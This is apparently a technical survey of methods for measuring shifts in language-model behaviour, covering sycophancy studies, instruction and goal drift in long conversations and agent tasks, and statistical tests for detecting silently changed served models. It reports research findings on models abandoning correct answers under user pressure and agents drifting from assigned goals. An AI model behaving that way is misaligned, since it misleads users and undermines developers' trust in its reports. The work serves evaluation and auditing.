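Claude Opus 5 didn't shift noticeably when the simulated user gave an opinion or challenged its answer. Across ten models, the ranking by how easily they gave way to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking for challenges, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single score for how easily a model gives way therefore depends heavily on what the simulated user says. It can also depend on the answer format. When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure often pushed them towards "no" whether the question was "Was the action wrong?" or "Was the action acceptable?", so a yes/no test should ask both forms of the question.

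Unlike the other kind of line, an opinion names the answer the user wants. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, reported that models give way more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the two mildest versions of SycEval's objections, only the early objection named an alternative answer. When they added one to the late objection, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14 to 49 percentage points in five tests on small open models. With an answer named in both objections, the timing effect that SycEval reported reversed in three of the five tests. Part of the rise may be mechanical, because a model that abandons its answer without being given an alternative can choose any of the others.

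Gupta and colleagues also found that the position of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives way. Putting the request for a letter-only reply in the original question instead of the objection raised the rate by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another. The two versions of the request differed slightly in wording, and the comparison used only 36 questions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

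### Giving way when certain and when unsure

Asking each question many times before presenting an opposing opinion shows how certain the model's answer was. Huang and Zhang collected 21 first answers to each story. The opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its first answers were most divided, and by 17.5 points on those where all 21 agreed. But the models answered most of the stories consistently, so those stories still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

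In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. They asked each question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new, wrong option and let the model keep its answer or switch. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when its earlier answers had all agreed and 21.9% when they hadn't. On medical diagnosis, the rates were much closer, at 16.6% and 18.1%.

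Guo and colleagues argue that a model shows pure sycophancy only when it switches an answer it is certain of, and that current tests consistently overestimate such sycophancy. Their data suggest that the overestimate is small, since leaving out the questions on which the model was uncertain lowered the average switch rate by only 2 to 3 points on each of the four question sets. Uncertainty matters much more for predicting how a model will behave on one difficult question.

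### When changing the answer is right

An objection can also lead a model to correct a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore measures two rates: the cave rate *k*, which is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate *c*, the share of wrong answers that it puts right. If the first answers have accuracy *a*, the objection changes accuracy by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

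Accuracy improves if *a*, the model's initial accuracy, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so its accuracy can fall even if *c* is greater than *k*.

Lee tested small open models with the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer. The table shows the results on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

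| Model | Longest reply | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With long replies, Qwen3 4B became more accurate after objections because its first-answer accuracy of 66% was below the break-even point of 76%. Lee concludes that tests should allow full replies, which seems right. But the results don't show that the objection itself caused the improvement. The models had to give their first answer without reasoning, so the second turn was their first chance to work through the question, and "Please check again" might have helped just as much.

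Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test includes a neutral control. When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer 98% of the time when it replied to an opposing opinion without showing any working. Overall, that opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate would count both models' changes as the same behaviour.

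Scoring changes by whether the new answer is correct can penalize a model for reasonably trusting good evidence that turns out to be misleading. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a tester should judge a change by the support available to the model at the time. By this standard, switching to a correct answer merely because the user insisted is a fault, even though it raises accuracy.

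Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, score the two kinds of change separately. If the first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one without giving a reason. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. The two scores are

yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure/all right first answers

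updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence/all wrong first answers

They also put "I think" in front of the same evidence to present it as the user's own opinion. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Yielding rate | Updating rate, reference note | Updating rate, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
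| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 8B yielded far less than the Llama models but accepted a reference note only slightly less often. This is close to what a developer would want, but training a model to resist pressure doesn't reliably produce it. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers, its yielding rate on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 points, but its updating rate also fell, by about 50 points. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed the drop in updating.

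Neither rate allows for changes that would have happened anyway. Models are often unsure about the questions they get wrong, so some of those answers would change after a neutral follow-up. If "Please check again" corrected 15% of the wrong answers and the evidence corrected 60%, the evidence would account for 45 of the 60 percentage points. An irrelevant note of the same length as the evidence would be a stricter control, because it also adds text to the conversation.

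Shapira and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off in current models. They had either the user or an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert, suggest an answer that contradicted the model's. The suggestion was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it seems to resist contradiction in general. The suggestion was part of the initial prompt in this comparison, but a source's reliability had similar effects when the researchers challenged models after a first answer.

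In open-ended conversations, the scorer has to decide whether the user has offered a reason. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, uses a judge model to flag reversals that follow pressure "without new reasons". This is harder than comparing two multiple-choice answers, so the tester should check some of the judge model's decisions by hand.

### Losing hold of earlier instructions

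An instruction in the system prompt, such as always replying in French, is supposed to hold for the whole conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested this by having two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own instruction. At each round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the other copy's reply, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. The test question didn't remain in the conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds.

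The researchers wrote 100 instructions and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. By the eighth round, Llama 2 70B, a leading open model of 2023, followed its instruction significantly less well and had begun to follow the other chatbot's instead. To check whether the other chatbot's instruction was responsible, the researchers removed it and still found drift.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to the instruction as the conversation gets longer. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they measured how much weight one part of the network gave to the instruction's tokens. The weight stayed fairly steady within each reply and dropped between turns. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because other things also change from turn to turn. Comparison with a filler conversation of equal length would show whether the subject matters as well as the length.

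Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a related problem, in which the user reveals a task a little at a time. They split 600 instructions into pieces. In a problem about snowballs, for example, the user first asks how long it will take a child to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds over later turns that the child makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

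The researchers tested 15 models, all since replaced by newer ones, and ran each condition ten times. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when the model received it all at once. Listing all the pieces in a single prompt gave 95% of the full-instruction score, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss. For two of the models, the researchers also added a final message that restated all the pieces. The table shows the average scores on four of the six tasks.

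| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one prompt | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last condition, the final message contains all the pieces, just as the single prompt does, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower, so the difference must come from the earlier turns. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guess at missing details, propose a solution too early, and then rely on it after the user has supplied the real details. They didn't test the full instruction after an unrelated conversation of equal length, so some of the 14 points could be due to the length of the conversation.

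Laban and Hayashi compared the ten scores for each instruction to separate lower ability from lower reliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores, which is close to the best run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the information arrived over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

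That conclusion depends on how they define ability. Four of the six tasks have only right or wrong answers, which score 100 or 0. If a model goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in six, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The measures would record this large fall in its chance of success only as a loss of reliability. The result does show that the models could often still solve the task, so trying again in a new conversation may help.

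Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received full instructions. Its unreliability stayed around 30 when the instructions arrived in pieces over several turns, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user intends, and report that a method for correcting this misunderstanding considerably reduces the loss. The two accounts are partly compatible, since guessing at missing details is one way to misunderstand a user.

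### Departing from a goal during a long task

Agents can take hundreds of actions with little supervision, so a small change in the goals they pursue can build up. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from a neutral baseline, either when it meets competing goals in its surroundings or after it has spent time on another goal as a step towards its main one. For example, an agent told to raise money for a project might keep raising money after it has enough.

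The tester assigns the agent a goal, has it make a series of decisions with and without pressure towards a competing goal, and compares how well its decisions serve the assigned goal. Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop and has to minimise waste. In a run without pressure, 97% of its early orders and 94% of its late ones fit that goal. In a second run of the same length, messages from colleagues urge it to raise profits, and the share falls from 97% to 80%. Since 3 points of this 17-point fall also occur without pressure, the remaining 14 are attributed to the competing goal.

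All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift more when the task required adaptation over a long period and when they faced adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. The researchers found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their input grows, which would mean that an agent repeats the kind of action that fills the record of its past actions instead of returning to its original goal. A tester could check this by varying the number of similar actions in a record of fixed length. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, argues that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

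Repeated runs are especially important for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered. If one run in five fails like this, a tester who does only three runs has a 51% chance of seeing no failures (0.8³). An average over many runs can also misleadingly suggest a gradual decline when most runs go well and a few fail badly.

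These collapses showed no clear connection with how full the model's context window was (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the main cause. According to the survey, software that compresses the earlier record to save space can also silently erase parts of it. If an erased part includes an instruction, the agent may seem to abandon a goal that is no longer in its input. A tester should therefore save exactly what the model received at each step and repeat the test with the original instruction restored.

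## Testing whether a served model has been changed

A model's answers can drift over time because the provider has changed the served model without telling users. For example, the provider may have quantized it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, to save money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025. Two of these incidents were blamed at the time on rogue employees and the other on a faulty update.

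A tester outside the company has only samples of the model's answers. If P(y | x) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* on the first date and Q(y | x) is the probability on the second, the question is whether

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer *y* and every prompt *x* in the test

Statisticians call testing whether a served model has changed a two-sample problem. A model can change without getting worse. An update might make it more accurate, or might correct 8% of the answers and spoil another 8%, leaving the score where it was. Both updates change the distribution of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between the answers of different versions of Llama models to programming problems. That distance explained only 39% of the variation in the gaps between their accuracy scores. Two versions that both solved under 10% of the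 problems could still be far apart on this measure, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

### The permutation test

Suppose a tester asks the Shakespeare question four times in January and gets four yeses, then asks it four times in April and gets one yes and three noes. A permutation test works out how often a difference this large would arise by chance:

1. Choose a measure of the difference. Here it is the gap between the shares of yeses, which is 75 percentage points.
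2. Pool the eight answers, which gives five yeses and three noes. If the model hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and any four of the eight answers could equally well have been the January ones.
3. List every way to split the eight answers into a January group and an April group of four each. There are 70.
4. Count the splits with a gap of at least 75 points.

| Yeses in the January group | Gap | Number of splits |
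|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 points | 5 |
| 3 | 25 points | 30 |
| 2 | 25 points | 30 |
| 1 | 75 points | 5 |

Ten of the 70 splits have a gap this large, so the *p*-value is 10/70, or 0.14. The drop from four yeses to one is therefore weak evidence of a change. Four yeses followed by four noes would give 2/70, or 0.029, the smallest *p*-value possible with this few answers.

With 50 answers from each date there are about 10²⁹ splits, so software tries a random selection of perhaps 1,000. If none of them matches the observed difference, simple counting gives a *p*-value of zero, which overstates the evidence. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which uses the same kind of test on bacterial DNA, avoids this by adding one to both counts:

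*p* = (shuffles with at least the observed difference + 1)/(all shuffles + 1)

The test works with any measure of difference, including those whose behaviour can't be derived from a formula. It assumes that answers collected on one date are independent. If a provider ran all the January requests on one type of processor and all the April requests on another, the test could report a change even though the weights were the same. Spreading each sample over several days reduces this risk.

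### Model Equality Testing

For long answers, a tester can't compare the shares of yes and no. Almost every 50-token answer is unique at ordinary temperatures, so two samples have nothing in common even when the model is unchanged. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar pairs of answers are, by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They compare only answers to the same prompt, and calculate

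distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart two sets of answers are, here by counting the word positions at which pairs of answers match. Suppose the January answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the April answers are "the dog ran" and "a dog ran". The two January answers match at two positions, and so do the two April answers. The four pairs that combine a January answer with an April one match at 1, 0, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1. Adding the two within-month counts and subtracting twice the cross-month average gives a distance of 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. A permutation test then shows whether this distance is larger than chance would produce.

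For a yes/no question, if similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the distance is 2(*p* − *q*)². This is twice the disagreement that remains after subtracting the noise floor, which is the run-to-run variation.

Counting matches by position is quick but can miss changes. If a model answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and an update makes it answer "New Angeles" and "Los York" instead, each word is as common in each position as before, so the true distance under this measure is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the measure needs fewer samples than more thorough ones to detect the changes that providers typically make.

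The test was tried on 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with ten answers per prompt from each version. At the 5% significance level, it typically detected a change 77.4% of the time. The changes were quantization and watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's choice of words so that the provider can later recognise its text. The table shows the detection rates for four of the models.

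| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The last column is a null test, and its results are close to the intended 5%. The other columns show that a pass means little unless you know how sensitive the test is for that model. For Gemma 2, the test flagged 8-bit weights no more often than it flagged an unchanged model.

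In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. They compared four Llama models from nine providers with Meta's published weights, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions. They flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that Together AI didn't see the results before publication.

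To test for change over time, the tester uses the endpoint's own earlier answers as the first sample, so the method also works for models whose weights are secret. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the method to agents by comparing which tools they choose. Because the choices come from a short list, the distance between two versions reduces to the squared difference in the share of choices that go to each tool, summed over all the tools.

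### Log-probability tracking

A sampled answer gives little information about the probabilities it was drawn from. If an update lowers the probability of a yes from 0.70 to 0.69, a tester who counts answers needs about 33,000 from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The same update moves the log probability of a yes from −0.357 to −0.371. If the provider discloses log probabilities and they fluctuate by less than that difference between requests, a tester can detect the change with a handful of requests.

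Chauvin and colleagues use this in log-probability tracking. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, of which providers disclose between 5 and 20. They repeat this several times at each date, average the log probability of each token, and calculate

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|)/*n*

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* at the two dates and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, *S* is (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. A token can drop off the list in some replies, and they then give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test turns *S* into a *p*-value.

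Further training or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its output on almost every prompt. Even a prompt consisting of the letter "x" can therefore reveal an update aimed at, say, medical advice. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only about one percentage point better than the single letter.

To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some were trained for between 1 and 512 more steps, some had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed, and others had random noise added to their weights. Applying these changes to five small open models gave 290 versions. The score in the table is the chance that the measured difference between the original and an altered version is larger than the measured difference between the original and itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

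| Method | Score | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. They appear to cover one request per prompt each hour, so a full test comparing ten requests with another ten would use 20 hours of data. Sending ten requests per prompt every hour would cost ten times as much, but the methods' relative costs would stay the same.

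The large difference in cost is the clearest result. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, but tracking could detect much smaller changes. It reliably detected the loss of a thousandth of a model's weights, compared with about a sixteenth for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to the weights. The benchmark simulated the noise from other users' requests but not from a mixture of hardware, so the scores may be too high for endpoints that run on several kinds of machine.

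### The record from 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. The study found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though about six would be expected at the average rate.

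For this study they replaced the *p*-value with a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's, and reported a change only if *S* exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule would therefore miss most of the subtle changes that the method can detect in TinyChange, so 37 is probably an undercount.

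No provider confirmed any of the changes the researchers asked about. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the tokens on the list changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens.

The method is limited mainly by the access that providers allow. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, disclosed log probabilities. Providers can also block requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

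### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the text alone by using border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

When only two tokens matter and the gap between their raw scores is *g*, the softmax formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the likelier one a probability of

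*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*g*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. If the tokens are exactly tied, *p* is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update opens a gap of 0.01. At temperature 1, *p* becomes 1/(1 + exp(−0.01)), or 50.25%, and a tester would need over 600,000 answers from each date to detect the change reliably. At temperature 0.001, *p* becomes 1/(1 + exp(−10)), which is over 99.99%. Where the model used to alternate between two answers, it now almost always gives the same one, and ten requests are enough to notice.

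Lowering the temperature helps only near a tie. If an update changes the gap by a small amount δ, the strength of the signal relative to the sampling noise, squared, is

*p*(1 − *p*)δ²/*T*²

for each answer. With a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is always 0.25, so cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the result from 0.25δ² to 25δ². With a gap of 1, the same cut reduces it from about 0.20δ² to 0.0045δ², because the model hardly ever picks the second token. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for any number of tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and vanishes if they aren't.

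Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding can create them. Rounding can also tip a near tie either way at temperature zero, as in the Feynman experiment. To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends each remaining prompt 50 times to record its normal mix of answers, and tests it again later to see whether the mix has changed.

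In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues compare the old and new samples by averaging the total variation distance over five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. For a prompt that used to split evenly between two answers, the distance over three new requests averages 0.25 if the model is unchanged, and is 0.5 if the model has settled on one of the two. They use this measure because the simplest rule, reporting a change whenever an answer appears in only one of the samples, often raises false alarms. With two equally likely answers, three new requests to an unchanged model will all give the same answer 25% of the time, so a test with five such prompts would raise a false alarm 76% of the time.

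On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, testing with border inputs scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs also detected a single step of further training, with a score of 0.87.

The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 2,000 prompts, they found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% when they included endpoints that have to produce some reasoning first. They chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the method may not work as often on the most expensive models. It also fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

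A separate trial monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them, recording that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. This is better evidence than the earlier study could offer, though one confirmed case doesn't show how many of the other seven changes were real.

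### Checking resold access

Many people use models through a relay, a company that resells access to models from several developers. A dishonest relay could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a relay's answers with those from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service, instead of comparing one provider's answers on two dates.

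Their test has five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong and distinctive habits when asked to choose at random. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the trusted source once, then 50 to each from the relay, which makes 250 requests per audit. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the number of times each option came up with the number expected if both sources had the same habits. The Cauchy combination test then merges the five *p*-values:

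*T* = average of tan[π(0.5 − *p*ᵢ)]

combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

A *p*-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while a very small one adds a large amount. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, *T* is about 64 and the combined *p*-value is 0.005. A clear difference on one prompt can therefore produce a small combined *p*-value even when the other prompts show no clear difference.

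Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and substituted each for every other. Almost all of the 240 substitutions gave average *p*-values of about 0.001 or less, even between models from the same developer. Unchanged models averaged 0.5 to 0.6, as they should. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was right over 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

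The same model can also fail if the relay runs it with different settings. When the researchers added instructions such as to answer in lowercase or in a particular format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the audits, although the relay was still serving it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that something differs from the developer's service, but not proof that the relay swapped the model.

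A relay could also send only some requests to the cheaper model. If the genuine model picks blue 60% of the time, the substitute picks it 20% of the time and the relay returns it 52% of the time, the substitute is probably handling a fifth of the requests. Miao and colleagues estimate this share from all five prompts together. In simulations where the substitute handled half of the requests, the estimate was typically off by 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by 3 points with 1,000. The simulations assumed that the relay treats every prompt alike and that the tester has samples from the substitute.

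### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A tester who runs a test at the 5% level every hour runs 8,760 tests a year and should expect about 438 false alarms even if the model never changes. Monitoring 189 endpoints this way would produce about 83,000 false alarms a year. If consecutive tests share some answers, the false alarms tend to cluster, which makes them look more like real changes, but the expected number stays the same.

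One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, use it to compare many features of a model's text at once, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, and conclude that the model has changed if any feature passes the stricter threshold. For a year of hourly tests, the threshold would be 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. The smallest nonzero *p*-value from a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles is 0.001, so the test would need about 175,000 shuffles to reach that threshold. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect.

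Requiring a change to last is often more practical, since a replaced model stays in place and most chance differences disappear. In the trial of border inputs, the distance had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule delays the alarm and misses temporary changes, such as a provider switching to a cheaper model at busy times. Another option is to collect new samples and test again after each alarm. If the samples are independent, two tests at the 5% level will both raise a false alarm 0.25% of the time, or about 22 times a year with hourly monitoring.

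### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. New weights, a new type of processor and a new version of the software that does the arithmetic can all shift the probabilities, and the more sensitive a test is, the more often harmless maintenance will trigger it. In their paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since even new hardware can affect whether researchers can reproduce a result. That is reasonable for research, but someone who runs a customer service chatbot would probably prefer a test that isn't triggered by such changes. Gao and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a model as genuine at either of two common levels of numerical precision.

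When a test raises no alarm, that result also applies only to the prompts and requests it used. For example, if a provider makes the model stop writing sooner, the first token after the prompt "x" may not change. Faults that affect only some requests, like those in incidents Anthropic has reported, are harder to detect because most answers are normal. If 10% of requests go to a different model, the probabilities move a tenth as far as in a complete swap, and the squared distance that Model Equality Testing measures is a hundredth as large.

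A provider that wants to deceive its users could recognise an unusual prompt such as "x" and send it to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids recognisable patterns of requests for this reason. The tester has to run a genuine copy of the model locally, so the method can't check models with secret weights.

A statistically significant change may still be too small to matter. A tester can detect one step of further training with a border input, but few users would notice the difference in conversation. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using a cheap test to decide when to run a fuller evaluation. The tester has to run the fuller evaluation on the original model in advance and save its answers, because the provider may no longer offer that model when the cheap test detects a change.

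## Measuring whether a model's behaviour has shifted

Tests of a served model can show that its answers have changed, but not whether it has become less accurate, more cautious or more willing to help with harmful requests. To find that out, a tester has to choose a behaviour, measure it the same way before and after, and work out how much the result would have varied even if the model had not changed. The best-known early study did this for only one of its tasks.

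### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1. They scored each task and measured how often a model's two versions gave different final answers, ignoring differences in wording. Both models are long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the problems of interpretation remain.

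| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The researchers reported a noise floor for one task, a set of 1,506 opinion poll questions. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%. Subtracting the average of these two rates from 27% leaves about 22 percentage points that run-to-run variation doesn't explain, which is good evidence of a real change.

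The size of the change is less clear, because at a temperature as low as 0.1 a small shift can reverse the usual answer of a model that scores two answers almost equally.

GPT-4 also gave opinions much less often, answering 97.6% of the poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. On a medical exam, its accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures would fit an update that turned about 8% of the answers from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. But Chen and colleagues gave no noise floor for the exam, so some of the changes may have been run-to-run variation.

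### What the falling scores measured

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study by Chen and colleagues, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. Their strongest example was the prime number test. The first version of the study used only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. A model that calls every number prime would score 100% on such a test, and one that calls every number composite would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites.

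When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that all four versions were guessing.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The June version of GPT-4 still called nearly everything composite, so its score of 51.1% is about what random guessing would give. The two teams' different choices of composite numbers may explain how the March version scored 84.0% despite the claim that it was guessing. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where over four fifths of composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. A model that detected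 easy factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on the first set and badly on the second. GPT-4's behaviour on this task changed, but the measured fall in accuracy depends heavily on which composite numbers are in the test.

The coding scores fell because of the output format. The June version of GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, its success rate had risen from 52% to 70%.

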